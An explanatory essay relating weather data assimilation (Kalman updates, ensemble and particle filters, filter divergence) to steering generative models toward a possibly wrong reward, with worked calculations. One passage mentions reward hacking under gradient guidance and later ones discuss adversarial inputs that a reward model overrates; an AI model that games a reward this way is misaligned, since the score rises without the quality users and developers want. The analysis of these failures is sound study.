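# What numerical weather prediction teaches about steering generative models with a wrong reward

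## What do weather forecasting and steered generation have in common?

Numerical weather prediction forecasts the weather by simulating the atmosphere on a computer. The simulation needs a starting point, but instruments don't measure the whole atmosphere, so weather centres estimate its current state by combining a recent forecast with new observations. Meteorologists call this data assimilation. A generative model learns from many examples, such as images, texts or protein sequences, to produce new ones of the same kind. Steering the model means changing how it is sampled, without retraining it, so that the samples score higher on a reward, a number assigned to each possible output. The pretrained model before steering is called the base model.

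Weather forecasting and steered generation use the same mathematics. Both start from a distribution over plausible possibilities and reweight it by a score for how well each possibility fits further information. Both also go wrong when the score is wrong. People who steer a model can rarely measure what they want (the true objective) directly, so they use a proxy reward. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives two typical cases, a confidence score from the protein-folding program AlphaFold2 as a proxy for a protein's stability and a trained predictor of aesthetic ratings as a proxy for an image's beauty. Weather centres have a similar problem because they know the errors in their instruments and forecasts only roughly. *Assimilation methods*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF),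 describes the study of those errors as an essential part of the centre's research, because they determine how much weight the forecast and the observations each receive.

### The forecast and analysis cycle

A weather model stores the state of the atmosphere as a long list of numbers for variables such as temperature, wind and humidity across the globe. In *Data assimilation concepts and methods*, Bouttier and Courtier (1999) report that the list had about six million numbers in ECMWF's winter 1998 model. They add that observations are usually far fewer than variables and are irregularly spaced. Observations alone therefore cannot determine the state. The best way to fill the gaps is with a short forecast from the previous estimate, because that forecast already carries the information in all the earlier observations.

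The centre runs its model forward a few hours from the last estimate. It then computes what each instrument should have read if the forecast were right, which may mean interpolating to a weather station's location or converting temperature and humidity into the radiation a satellite would measure. The difference between the actual reading and the predicted one is called the innovation. The centre corrects the forecast by some part of the innovations, starts a new forecast from the corrected state, and repeats the cycle. ECMWF's *Data assimilation* calls the short forecast the "background" and the correction step the "analysis", a word meteorologists also use for the corrected state.

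How large a part of the innovation to accept is the central question of the whole subject, and Bayes' rule answers it.

### Bayes' rule and the Kalman update

Let x be the unknown quantity and y an observation of it. Bayes' rule states that

p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y).

The prior p(x) is the belief about x before the observation y. The likelihood p(y | x) is the probability of that observation for each possible value of x. Their product, rescaled to sum to one over x, is the posterior p(x | y), the belief about x after the observation.

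Blayo (2025), in *An introduction to data assimilation*, works through the rule for a single temperature. A forecast gives 19 °C and a thermometer reads 21 °C. Suppose that both errors follow the bell-shaped Gaussian curve, that neither source is biased, and that the two errors are independent. Write m for the forecast, P for the forecast error variance (the mean square of the forecast's error) and R for the observation error variance. The prior is then proportional to exp(−(x − m)²/2P) and the likelihood to exp(−(y − x)²/2R). Multiplying them adds the exponents:

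−(x − m)²/2P − (y − x)²/2R.

This is again a quadratic in x, so the posterior is again Gaussian, with some new mean m′ and new variance P′. Matching the terms in x² gives 1/P′ = 1/P + 1/R. Matching the terms in x gives m′/P′ = m/P + y/R. A little rearrangement turns these into the scalar Kalman update:

K = P/(P + R)

m′ = m + K(y − m)

P′ = (1 − K)P

The gain K is the fraction of the innovation that is added to the forecast. Suppose the forecast has an error variance of 4 (a typical error of 2 °C) and the thermometer has one of 1. The innovation is 2 °C and the gain is 4/5, so the new estimate is 19 + 0.8 × 2 = 20.6 °C, with a variance of 0.8. If the thermometer's error variance R were also 4, the gain would be 1/2 and the new estimate would be 20 °C, with a variance of 2.

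The formula for P′ does not include the observed value y. If the thermometer had read 35 °C, the estimate would have jumped to 31.8 °C, but the variance would still have been 0.8. The update assumes that P and R are correct, so even a reading far from the forecast makes the result look more certain.

The uncertainty grows again between observations. If the model multiplies small errors by 1.5 before the next observation and adds errors of its own with variance 0.2, the error variance grows from 0.8 to 1.5² × 0.8 + 0.2 = 2.0, and the next gain is two thirds. The Kalman filter alternates between forecast and update in this way, for all the variables at once.

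### Ensembles, and two ways to correct them

With six million variables, P is a table with six million rows and six million columns, and each entry records how the errors in two variables are related. No forecasting centre can store that table or carry it forward in time. The atmosphere is also chaotic, so small differences in the starting state grow into quite different weather some days later, at a rate that depends on the weather of the day. Vetra-Carvalho (2018), in *The Ensemble Kalman filter*, describes the usual way around both difficulties. Forecasters run the model from a few dozen slightly different starting states and use the spread of the resulting forecasts, called an ensemble, to estimate the mean and the errors.

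ECMWF runs 51 forecasts side by side, but its main method of analysis searches for a single model trajectory. *4D-Var for numerical weather prediction* (Bonavita and Lean, 2021) explains that ECMWF and most other global centres look for the trajectory that best fits the background and all the observations over a window of typically 6 to 12 hours. ECMWF adopted this method, 4D-Var, in 1997, at first with error statistics that stayed the same whatever the weather. According to ECMWF's *Fifty years of data assimilation at ECMWF*, these fixed statistics often misrepresented the forecast's errors in fast-changing conditions such as a developing tropical cyclone. Since 2010, ECMWF has therefore also run an ensemble of 4D-Var analyses, each with slightly altered observations and model (ECMWF, *Fact sheet*). Two simpler methods are more useful for comparison with generative models because both work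 directly on a set of samples.

The ensemble Kalman filter moves each member of the ensemble toward the reading. For example, three forecasts of 17, 19 and 21 °C have a mean of 19 and a sample variance of 4. With the same thermometer reading of 21 °C and R = 1, the gain is again 0.8, so each member moves 0.8 of the way to the reading, and they end at 20.2, 20.6 and 21. The mean is right, but the variance is 0.16 instead of the 0.8 given by Bayes' rule. The "stochastic" version of the filter therefore adds a random error with variance R, drawn separately for each member, before comparing the member with the reading. Its originators added the error to the actual reading, but Vetra-Carvalho prefers to add it to the member's predicted reading, because the actual one already contains an error. Both methods restore the correct variance on average.

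A particle filter leaves the members, now called particles, where they are and weights each one in proportion to the likelihood. In the example, the weights are about 0.0003 for 17 °C, 0.12 for 19 °C and 0.88 for 21 °C. The filter then resamples by drawing three new particles from the old ones with these probabilities, so that likely particles are duplicated and unlikely ones are dropped. About two times in three, all the new particles are copies of the one at 21 °C, which is a small example of weight collapse.

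The ensemble Kalman filter and the particle filter have different weaknesses. The ensemble Kalman filter uses only means and variances, as if every distribution were Gaussian. Vetra-Carvalho gives the example of a forecast in which moderate and heavy rain are both likely, followed by an observation that fits only moderate rain. A particle filter handles this correctly by dropping the heavy-rain particles. An ensemble Kalman filter moves them part of the way toward the observation, and may leave them at amounts in between that were not likely in the forecast. But a particle filter only reweights its particles, so it cannot produce a state that none of them already occupies. If all the forecasts are far from the truth, it can only favor those closest to the observation.

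### How generative models produce their outputs

Diffusion models produce most generated images and many designed proteins. During training, a program adds random noise to each example, in amounts from slight to overwhelming, and a neural network called the denoiser learns to estimate the clean original from the noisy version. To generate an output, the sampler starts from pure noise. The denoiser estimates the clean output, and the sampler moves a small step towards that estimate and usually adds a little fresh noise. They repeat this at decreasing noise levels until a clean output remains.

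*Using Diffusion Models to do Data Assimilation* (Hodyss and Morzfeld, 2025) analyses a case where the training data follow a Gaussian distribution. In that case, the ideal denoiser performs a Kalman update, the same calculation as in the thermometer example. The noisy value takes the role of the observation, and the variance of the added noise takes the role of R. For data with mean 19 and variance 4, a noisy value of 21 with noise variance 1 gives an estimate of 20.6. The base model's knowledge of typical outputs acts as the prior at every step.

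Most language models are autoregressive, which means they build a text from left to right, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the sampler draws one and appends it. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Ordinarily, a token stays once drawn, whereas an image diffusion model revises the entire picture at each step. Some language models also use diffusion, and these commonly begin with a row of blanks and fill them in over several passes.

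### Three ways of steering

Almost all steering methods aim at the same target, the tilted distribution:

tilted probability of x ∝ base probability of x × exp(λ × reward of x).

The number λ is the reward strength. At λ = 0 the base model is unchanged, and as λ grows the samples concentrate on the highest-scoring outputs that the base model can produce. Uehara and colleagues write the same formula with α = 1/λ. They point out that the tilted distribution is also the best trade-off between a high average reward and a small Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model, where α is the weight on the divergence. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

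Generation takes many steps, but the reward usually applies only to the finished output, so a sampler needs a forecast of the reward at each intermediate step. The right forecast, which Uehara and colleagues call the soft value function, comes from averaging exp(λ × reward) over all the ways the base model might complete the partial output, then taking the logarithm and dividing by λ. If a partial text has two equally probable endings with rewards 0 and 2, and λ is 1, the soft value is about 1.43, which is above the plain average of 1 because the exponential gives more weight to the higher reward. A sampler that multiplied the base model's probabilities at each step by exp(λ × soft value) would draw from the tilted distribution exactly. In practice nobody can compute the soft value for a large model, so every method approximates it or does without it.

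At every denoising step, gradient guidance computes the direction in which a small change to the sample would most increase the predicted reward, and adds a push in that direction to the ordinary denoising move. A common shortcut is to evaluate the reward on the denoiser's current estimate of the clean output. The method needs a differentiable reward, which rules out many of the physics simulations that chemists use as rewards. It also does not carry over directly to tokens, which cannot change by small amounts. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) lists two further drawbacks: the amount of computation needed to get gradients through large networks, and a tendency to reward hacking, in which the score rises without the quality it was meant to measure.

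Resampling requires only the reward's value. The sampler keeps a population of partly finished outputs, weights each by an estimate of its soft value, copies the promising ones and discards the rest. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) describes a version that does this at every step. The method is a particle filter applied to a different subject, and both are called sequential Monte Carlo. It also works for language models, where the particles are partly written texts.

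The simplest method is best-of-n, which draws n complete samples from the base model, scores them and keeps the one with the highest reward. Here n takes the place of λ. With 99 samples and no ties, an average of one per cent of the base model's outputs would score higher than the winner. Uehara and colleagues note that the method becomes inefficient when high rewards are rare.

*Steepest Guidance* (2026) groups resampling and best-of-n as selection methods and contrasts them with gradient guidance. The two weather filters differ in a similar way. Selection, like a particle filter, depends on what the base model proposes, whereas gradient guidance, like an ensemble Kalman filter, can move a sample to places the base model would seldom reach. However, the Kalman filter computes its moves from the spread of the ensemble, while gradient guidance uses the slope of the reward.

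### The correspondences

| Weather forecasting | Steered generation | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Base model | Close: each is the prior in Bayes' rule |
| Observation likelihood | exp(λ × reward) | Close in form: each multiplies the prior. Uehara and colleagues treat the case where the reward is a known log-likelihood, and there the two coincide at λ = 1 |
| Observation error variance R | Inverse reward strength 1/λ | Close in effect: a small R and a large λ both pull the result harder towards the score |
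| Assimilation cycle | Denoising step | Loose: a weather filter receives new data each cycle, while a sampler evaluates the same reward again |

R corresponds to 1/λ because 1/R multiplies the squared misfit in the Gaussian likelihood just as λ multiplies the reward. But R describes an instrument and a weather centre can check it against data, whereas someone usually picks λ because the outputs look good.

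A forecasting cycle corresponds only loosely to a denoising step, for two reasons. First, each cycle brings new readings, so a good reading may offset a bad one six hours later, whereas evaluating the same reward model again adds no independent evidence and repeats any error. If a forecaster entered the single reading of 21 °C twice, as if it came from two thermometers, the variance would fall from 0.8 to 0.44 without any new information. A correctly built sampler avoids this double counting by spreading one reward over all its steps. Second, Hodyss and Morzfeld stress that a weather filter rebuilds its prior in every cycle from the latest ensemble, while a diffusion model trained once on past data keeps the same prior throughout, and that the "time" in which it removes noise is not physical time. The lecture notes *Data Assimilation and Inverse Problems* (2018) describe filters that more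 closely resemble denoising, because they run in an artificial time and move in stages from the prior to the posterior for one fixed set of data.

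## When is a reward a likelihood, and what makes it a wrong one?

A thermometer reading is an event in the world, and its likelihood describes how thermometers behave, but a reward is usually just a score. So although multiplying a base model's probabilities by exp(λ × reward) looks like Bayes' rule, it isn't obviously an instance of it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the tilted distribution in two ways. One treats it as the solution to a trade-off and needs no likelihood. The other uses Bayes' rule, which requires inventing an event to condition on. The paper is about fine-tuning language models on human feedback, which changes the model's weights, but steering has the same target distribution.

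### The best trade-off between reward and divergence

Let p(x) be the base model's probability of an output x, let r(x) be its reward, and let q be any other distribution from which one might sample. If only the average reward counts, the best q puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model:

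J(q) = (average of r(x) under q) − (1/λ) KL(q ‖ p)

The divergence KL(q ‖ p) is the average under q of log[q(x)/p(x)]. Now write Z for the sum of p(x) exp(λr(x)) over all outputs, so that the tilted distribution is p_λ(x) = p(x) exp(λr(x))/Z. Multiplying J by λ and collecting the logarithms gives

λJ(q) = log Z − KL(q ‖ p_λ).

Z does not depend on q, and a divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. So J is largest when q is the tilted distribution.

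Suppose the base model produces text A with probability 0.9 and text B with probability 0.1, their rewards are 0 and 2, and λ is 1. The tilted probabilities are 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B. The average reward is 0.90 and the divergence is 0.41, so J is 0.49. Leaving the base model unchanged gives J = 0, and always producing B gives J = 2 − 2.30 = −0.30.

The number λ only sets how much extra reward justifies a given departure from the base model, and at no point in this argument is the reward used as evidence.

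### Conditioning on an event called "optimal"

The Bayesian derivation comes from control as inference, a way of turning decision problems into probability problems that Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out for agents that act over many time steps. Levine adds to each step a yes-or-no variable O, which equals 1 if the step is "optimal", and defines its probability as the exponential of the reward. For a single output, with the reward strength included, the definition is

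p(O = 1 | x) = exp(λr(x)).

Bayes' rule then gives p(x | O = 1) = p(x) exp(λr(x)) / p(O = 1). This is the tilted distribution again, and p(O = 1) is the constant Z.

A probability cannot exceed one, so the reward must never be positive. Levine notes that this is easy to arrange if the reward has an upper limit, because one can subtract the maximum from every score. In the example, the rewards become −2 and 0, text A is "optimal" with probability 0.14 and text B with probability 1, and Bayes' rule gives 0.55 and 0.45 as before. Subtracting 10 instead would make the probabilities of being "optimal" about 0.00005 and 0.0003 and give the same answer. Only the ratio of these probabilities affects the result, so nobody could check the individual values against anything.

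If the reward has no upper limit, no constant can scale exp(λr) into a probability. Levine then drops the event and treats the exponential as a weight, which leads to the same calculations. But the weighted distribution may not exist. If the base model is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 and the reward is x², the weighted density is proportional to exp(−x²/2 + λx²). When λ is one half or more, this does not shrink as x grows, so it cannot be normalized. A language model with a length limit avoids the problem because it has finitely many possible outputs, so its reward has a maximum.

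Levine concedes that the definition of O may look "peculiar and arbitrary". *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the likelihood as "really just a non-negative weighting term", and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the whole framework as computation rather than statistical inference.

A more damaging criticism is that the exponentiated reward takes no account of uncertainty about the reward itself. Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue make it in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023), as O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu did earlier in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020). In their example, an agent stands at one end of a corridor whose far end holds a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each step towards it carries a small penalty. The ideal agent walks straight to the end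 once to find out which reward is there. An agent that uses exponentiated rewards is as likely to leave as to continue at every step, so the number of attempts it needs doubles with each step added to the corridor. A steered model does not explore in this way, so it does not suffer the same delay, but uncertainty about the reward is still missing, because exp(λr) gives a score the same weight whether or not the text resembles what the raters saw.

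Conditioning on success also assumes some control over random outcomes. Levine shows that when an action has random consequences, the method bases its value mainly on the best outcome, even if bad ones are likely, which makes the agent seek risk. The soft value is optimistic in the same way, but this is justified because the sampler will also choose the ending. It would not be justified if a model's reward depended on how a stranger answered its email.

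### Which rewards are genuine likelihoods?

Some rewards describe a real event. A rule that a text must contain no curse words gives a likelihood of 1 or 0, and conditioning on it means discarding the texts that break it. Korbak and colleagues also give the example of a reward equal to a classifier's log probability that a text is inoffensive. At λ = 1 the exponential of this reward is the probability itself, so steering is Bayes' rule, provided that the classifier's probabilities are accurate. At λ = 2 the probability is squared, which counts the one classifier's judgment twice, as if two independent judges had both passed the text.

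Measurements also give rewards that are genuine likelihoods. When people use diffusion models to sharpen blurred pictures or reconstruct images of black holes, the reward is the log-likelihood of data that an instrument recorded. Geyfman, Draxler and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Test-Time Guidance for Bayesian Inference*, write both measurements and arbitrary rewards as p(y | x) = exp(r), and call the observation y "an abstract placeholder" for the task. But only the measurements come from an instrument whose errors someone can study.

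### Rewards with a target and rewards without one

Two simple rewards show how much depends on the shape of the score. Take a base model that is Gaussian with mean m and variance P, and a reward of −(x − a)², which is highest at x = a. Its exponential is exp(−λ(x − a)²). The likelihood of a Gaussian observation with value a is exp(−(x − a)²/2R), so the two are identical when

R = 1/(2λ).

With m = 19, P = 4, a = 21 and λ = 0.5, this is the thermometer example, and the steered distribution has mean 20.6 and variance 0.8. As λ grows, the mean approaches 21 but never exceeds it.

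Now let the reward be x itself, so that a higher value is always better. The exponent is −(x − m)²/2P + λx, and completing the square turns it into −(x − m − λP)²/2P plus a constant. The steered distribution is therefore a Gaussian with mean m + λP and the original variance P. With the same base model, λ = 0.5 gives a mean of 21 °C and λ = 5 gives 39 °C. The reward has no target value, so the mean rises without limit as λ grows. Without an observed value to compare with the forecast, there is no innovation.

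Many learned rewards are probably closer to the linear case, because developers train them to predict which of two texts a person will prefer. Such comparisons show which direction is better but not where to stop. This fits a result that Korbak and colleagues list as unexplained by the Bayesian view. Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 that, as they trained a language model on human feedback, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the original model. In the linear example, the average reward rises by λP and the divergence is λ²P/2, so the gain equals √(2P × divergence). This requires only that the scores of the base model's text have a Gaussian distribution. The explanation comes from the calculation here, not from Korbak and colleagues, and it assumes that training passes through tilted distributions, which real training does only approximately.

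### Five kinds of wrong reward

Weather centres sort observation errors by cause because different causes need different treatment. Errors in rewards can be sorted the same way. The five kinds below are this report's own classification, with counterparts from the weather literature.

A reward may favor the right output but have the wrong strength, because λ gives it too much or too little weight. The weather counterpart is a misstated R or P, since the gain depends on their ratio. Eyre and Hilton (2010), in *Beyond optimal estimation*, note that forecasters can estimate the global average of forecast error quite well, but the error varies a great deal from place to place and over time.

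A reward may have a constant bias, which always displaces its peak in the same direction. Laloyaux's ECMWF lecture *Biases in observations* gives the example of sea temperatures that sailors measured in buckets, which were about 0.4 °C too cold. One channel of an infrared sounder on the NOAA-14 satellite read 2.0 °C too high compared with the forecast, while the same channel on NOAA-16 had no significant bias. For rewards, Korbak and colleagues mention raters who favour particular varieties of a language. The bias has to affect which outputs score best, because a constant added to every score, such as five points, cancels and changes nothing.

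Independent noise varies from one output to the next and averages to zero, like the noise in an instrument's electronics. The nearest equivalent in a reward is disagreement between raters. Korbak and colleagues quote two studies in which pairs of raters agreed only 68% and 72% of the time, although some of that disagreement reflects real differences in taste. Errors are rarely fully independent in either field. *Observation errors* (Bormann, 2026), another ECMWF lecture, lists satellite channels that share errors because they are sensitive to the same clouds, and a reward model that overrates a text will probably overrate a paraphrase of it too. The noise in a trained reward model is also fixed, so scoring the same text again returns the same error.

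Rare large errors are a different problem from noise. Laloyaux leaves gross errors to separate quality checks rather than the bias correction. For reward models, the equivalent is an adversarial example, an input that gets a high score for no good reason. Steering favors outputs with high scores, including these errors, whereas a forecast is not drawn to a broken thermometer. Suppose one output in a million has a reward that is 20 points too high, and all the others score about the same. At λ = 1, the error multiplies that output's weight by about 485 million, giving it 99.8% of the probability in the tilted distribution.

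Finally, a reward may measure the wrong thing. Meteorologists call the equivalent problem representation error, and Janjić, Bormann and colleagues (2018), in *On the representation error in data assimilation*, distinguish it from instrument error. An accurate barometer at the centre of a strong tropical cyclone may still read far below the forecast, because the model's grid is too coarse to contain such a sharp low. Similarly, if screening misses a cloud, a satellite's temperature measurement partly measures the cloud. A reward trained on raters from the United States and Southeast Asia, as in some of the studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, may predict those raters' judgments very well and other people's badly. Janjić and colleagues add the variances of representation error and instrument error to obtain R. This works for weather partly because the state they want to estimate is defined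 by what the model can resolve, whereas we have no comparable definition of what a reward for good writing should measure.

### What a wrong reward costs

A short calculation lets us compare most of these errors on one scale. We derive it here for steering, but the unbiased case follows a formula that weather centres already use.

Suppose there is one desired output x*, and that it is a typical product of the base model: a draw from a Gaussian with mean m and variance P. The reward is −(x − y)², and its peak y equals x* plus an error. The error is independent of x*, with average b (the bias) and variance R*. Whoever steers the model does not know R* and picks some λ, which amounts to assuming R = 1/(2λ). The steered distribution is then centred on m + K(y − m), with gain K = P/(P + R). The distance of that centre from the desired output is

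(1 − K)(m − x*) + K(y − x*).

Squaring this and averaging gives the expected squared error. The cross term vanishes, because m − x* averages to zero and is independent of the reward's error:

squared error of the centre = (1 − K)²P + K²(R* + b²).

The first term is the base model's error, which steering reduces, and the second is the reward's error, which steering adds. The sum is smallest at K = P/(P + R* + b²). Without steering, K is zero and the squared error is P. Setting the sum equal to P and solving for K shows that steering is worse than not steering once K exceeds twice its best value. The table gives the results for P = 1 and R* = 1.

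| λ | Assumed R | Gain K | Variance of steered samples | Squared error, b = 0 | Squared error, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no steering | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 1.66 |

With an unbiased reward, steering ten times too confidently (R = 0.1 instead of 1) loses most of the benefit, but the error stays below the unsteered value of 1. A bias of 1 in the reward raises the error to 1.66 at the same setting. The steered samples have a variance of 0.09 in both cases.

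The errors change little around the best λ, so a moderate mistake in the reward's strength does little harm, at least when the reward has no other fault. With no bias, any λ between 0.25 and 1 gives a squared error of 0.56 or less. This may partly explain why Fisher reported, in *The Sensitivity of Analysis Errors to the Specification of Background Error Covariances*, that recent changes to ECMWF's assumed forecast errors had made surprisingly little difference.

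Weather centres call the region beyond the limit the danger zone. Eyre and Hilton use the same error formula, without the bias, to study what happens when the assumed forecast error variance P is wrong. If R is correctly set to 1 and P is assumed to be 1, the analysis is worse than the forecast when the true P is below one third. For steering, this means that the better the base model is, the less reward it takes to do harm. Bormann varies the assumed observation error instead and concludes that overstating it is safer, because that never makes the analysis worse than the forecast. Understating it can, but only if the observation's true error is larger than the forecast's.

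Bormann's rule is about random errors, and bias weakens it. Even if R equals R*, the formula gives a worse result than no steering when b² is greater than P + R*, which in the example means a bias above 1.41. Rare large errors increase R*. If one reward in a hundred is off by 10, in either direction, R* rises by 1, as much as a constant bias of 1 adds to the total. A smaller λ limits the damage from bias and from rare large errors, but it also weakens the 99 rewards that were fine.

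The formula does not cover a reward that measures the wrong thing, because the error in such a reward depends on the desired output. In the extreme case, the reward's peak is unrelated to x*. If the peak then varies around m with variance V, the squared error of the centre becomes P + K²V, so any steering makes it worse. A weak enough push is therefore guaranteed to help only if the reward tracks the right quantity.

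Judging single samples can hide the harm. A sample's expected squared error is that of the centre plus the variance of the samples around it. In the example, this total is 2 without steering and 1.66 + 0.09 = 1.75 with steering at λ = 5 and b = 1. The total falls because the samples vary less, even though the centre has moved further from the desired output. Steering reduces the error of single samples until the gain reaches three times the best gain for the centre, compared with twice for the error of the centre itself.

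The most doubtful assumption is that the desired output is typical of the base model. This is a reasonable goal in forecasting, where centres adjust their ensembles so that the real atmosphere looks like one more member. But people often steer a generative model because they want something it rarely produces, such as an unusually stable protein. Suppose the desired output lies three standard deviations from the base model's mean, and the reward is unbiased with R* = 1. The best gain is then 0.9 instead of 0.5, and the λ of 5 that was far too strong in the table is almost right. Its squared error is 0.90, compared with 2.5 for the "correct" λ of 0.5 and 9 for no steering. Judging whether a reward is too strong therefore requires some idea of how unusual the desired output is. There may also be no single desired output. The atmosphere has one true state, but as Korbak and colleagues argue,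 people would not want a language model to produce only its best text, even if the reward could identify it.

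## How does a weather filter lose track of the weather?

A single update with a badly chosen variance often does limited harm. In the previous section's example, an unbiased reward applied ten times too confidently still gave a better result than no steering. But a weather filter makes an update every few hours and starts each forecast from the last analysis, so a mistake in one cycle's variance carries into the next. If the variance is too small, the filter's estimate can drift far from the true state while its calculated uncertainty stays small. Meteorologists call this filter divergence.

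A filter starts to lose track of the weather when its reported forecast error variance P is smaller than the real one. The gain P/(P + R) is then also too small, so the analysis uses too little of the innovation and keeps too much of the forecast's error. The update still lowers the reported variance, regardless of the reading's value. Before the next reading, the model adds new error that the filter doesn't count, so the next gain is even smaller and the estimate drifts away from the readings.

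### Ordinary divergence, cycle by cycle

Suppose a forecaster tracks the temperature of a lake with the thermometer from the earlier example (R = 1), starting from a forecast with error variance 4. Between readings, the lake warms or cools by a random amount with variance 0.2, but the forecaster's model treats the temperature as constant. A correct filter would add 0.2 to the error variance before each update, but the forecaster's filter adds nothing.

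The reported variance after n readings follows from 1/P = 1/4 + n. To find the actual error variance A, apply the filter's gain K to the errors that really occur:

new A = (1 − K)²(A + 0.2) + K²R.

The first cycle has no 0.2 because the initial variance of 4 is correct. Price (1968), in *An analysis of the divergence problem in the Kalman filter*, derived a general recursion of this kind that covers many variables and allows for errors in both the dynamics and the noise variances. For the lake, the recursion gives the values below. The gain equals the reported variance here because R is 1.

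| Cycle | Gain and reported variance | Actual error variance | Error variance of the correct filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.30 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 3.27 | 0.36 |

The actual error falls for the first four cycles, and the filter seems to work. From the sixteenth cycle on, its temperature estimate is worse than the latest thermometer reading alone. By the fiftieth, the typical error is 1.8 °C, but the filter's own estimate of that error is 0.14 °C.

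The same omission hardly matters if the model multiplies errors by 1.5 between readings, as in the earlier example of a chaotic atmosphere. The reported variance then settles at 0.56 and the actual variance at 0.63, compared with 0.61 for a correct filter. The growth raises P before every update, which keeps the gain from shrinking to zero. A filter is therefore most at risk when its own calculation shows no error growth, either because the quantity changes slowly or because, as described below, the ensemble has no spread in the direction of the error.

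### Divergence in spacecraft tracking

Engineers estimating spacecraft orbits ran into this problem decades before meteorologists had ensemble Kalman filters. By April 1965 NASA had a contractor's report on the Kalman filter's stability in this use, Sherman's *Study to Investigate the Stability in Orbit Determination* (1965). Two years later, *Adaptive Filtering* (Jazwinski and Bailie, 1967) described the same sequence as in the lake. Any practical model of an orbit leaves out some forces. The omission makes little difference while the filter's uncertainty is large, but very precise tracking data soon reduce the uncertainty until the omitted forces matter. The innovations, which the paper calls residuals, then grow, and they do so sooner with better instruments. Jazwinski and Bailie credit a January 1967 report by S. F. Schmidt with the first treatment of divergence caused by model error.

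A more accurate model would be the obvious cure, but they considered it often impractical. Instead they added artificial noise to the model and set its variance q from the latest innovation. In one dimension, their rule is

q = (innovation)² − (P + R), or zero if that is negative.

Here P + R is the filter's predicted average for the squared innovation. After twenty cycles on the lake, it is about 1.05. If a reading is 1.58 °C from the forecast, the squared innovation is 2.5, so the rule adds 1.45 to P and the gain jumps from 0.05 to 0.60. A large chance error in a reading can also trigger the rule, but Jazwinski and Bailie argue that this does no permanent damage, because later readings bring P down again. They reject estimating one fixed q from all the data, because the estimate would settle at a constant and the residuals would start growing again. They also thought adjusting R would be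 less useful against divergence, because a larger R slows the decline of P but cannot make P rise.

Part of the difficulty was that the right variances were often unknown. *Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters*, a report from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, notes that engineers tracking missiles, planes and spacecraft often lacked precise statistics for the noise in either the model or the observations. Fitzgerald (1971), in *Divergence of the Kalman filter*, showed that the mean-square error can grow without limit and that assuming more model noise may or may not correct it. Fitzgerald also distinguished "true" from "apparent" divergence. As engineers commonly use these terms, the error in true divergence grows forever, while in apparent divergence it levels off above the value the filter reports. The lake filter shows true divergence, while its chaotic variant shows only slight apparent divergence.

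### How an ensemble becomes overconfident

A weather ensemble can lose its spread even when the model is perfect. One reason is that it has few members. Fifty forecasts differ from their mean in at most 49 independent directions, but the state has millions of variables. In every other direction, the ensemble's estimated error is zero. In the directions it covers, the estimated variance has sampling error. *High Dimensional Ensemble Kalman Filter* (2025) traces filter divergence to this sampling error, which makes the forecast variances too small.

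Chance errors make the variance too small more often than too large, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose the true P and R are both 1, so the correct gain and the correct analysis variance are both 0.5. Suppose also that the ensemble estimates P as 0.4 half the time and 1.6 the other half, which is roughly the scatter to expect from six members. The estimate is right on average. The gains are 0.29 and 0.62, and the actual error variance, (1 − K)² + K², averages 0.56. This is a little worse than 0.5 because the ensemble has few members.

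The variance estimated from the ensemble, however, averages only 0.45. Meteorologists call this effect inbreeding, because the filter corrects the members with a gain computed from those same members. When the members happen to lie too close together, the gain is too small and the estimated variance is far too small. When they happen to lie too far apart, the larger gain shrinks their spread more strongly, so the overestimate doesn't make up for the underestimate. If the gain came from a separate set of forecasts, the corrected ensemble's variance would average 0.56, the correct value, though the ensemble would be no more accurate. Some weather centres do this by dividing the ensemble into groups and correcting each group with a gain computed from the others.

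Errors in the model itself also cause the filter to lose track of the weather, in the same way as in the lake example. The ensemble members share one set of equations, so their forecasts can all be similar and wrong.

Nonlinearity is another cause, because it produces forecasts that a mean and a variance describe badly. If a storm is equally likely to pass one unit north or one unit south of a town, its forecast position has mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose an observation with error variance R = 1 then places the storm at the town. The observation fits both tracks equally well, so under Bayes' rule they remain equally likely and the variance stays at 1. The Kalman update halves the variance to 0.5, although the forecaster has learned nothing about which way the storm will go.

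### Catastrophic divergence

A filter that diverges in the ordinary way may still produce plausible weather that doesn't match the actual weather. Harlim and Majda (2010), in *Catastrophic filter divergence in filtering nonlinear dissipative systems*, distinguished this from a much more severe failure, in which the estimates grow too large for the computer to store (machine infinity) even though the true system stays within fixed bounds.

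They demonstrated both failures in Lorenz-96, a toy atmosphere with variables arranged in a ring like weather stations around a circle of latitude. Each variable x_i changes at the rate

x_{i−1}(x_{i+1} − x_{i−2}) − x_i + F.

The product passes energy between neighbours without creating any, the term −x_i acts as friction, and the constant F drives the system. When the values become large, friction removes energy faster than F adds it, so the true solution cannot grow without limit.

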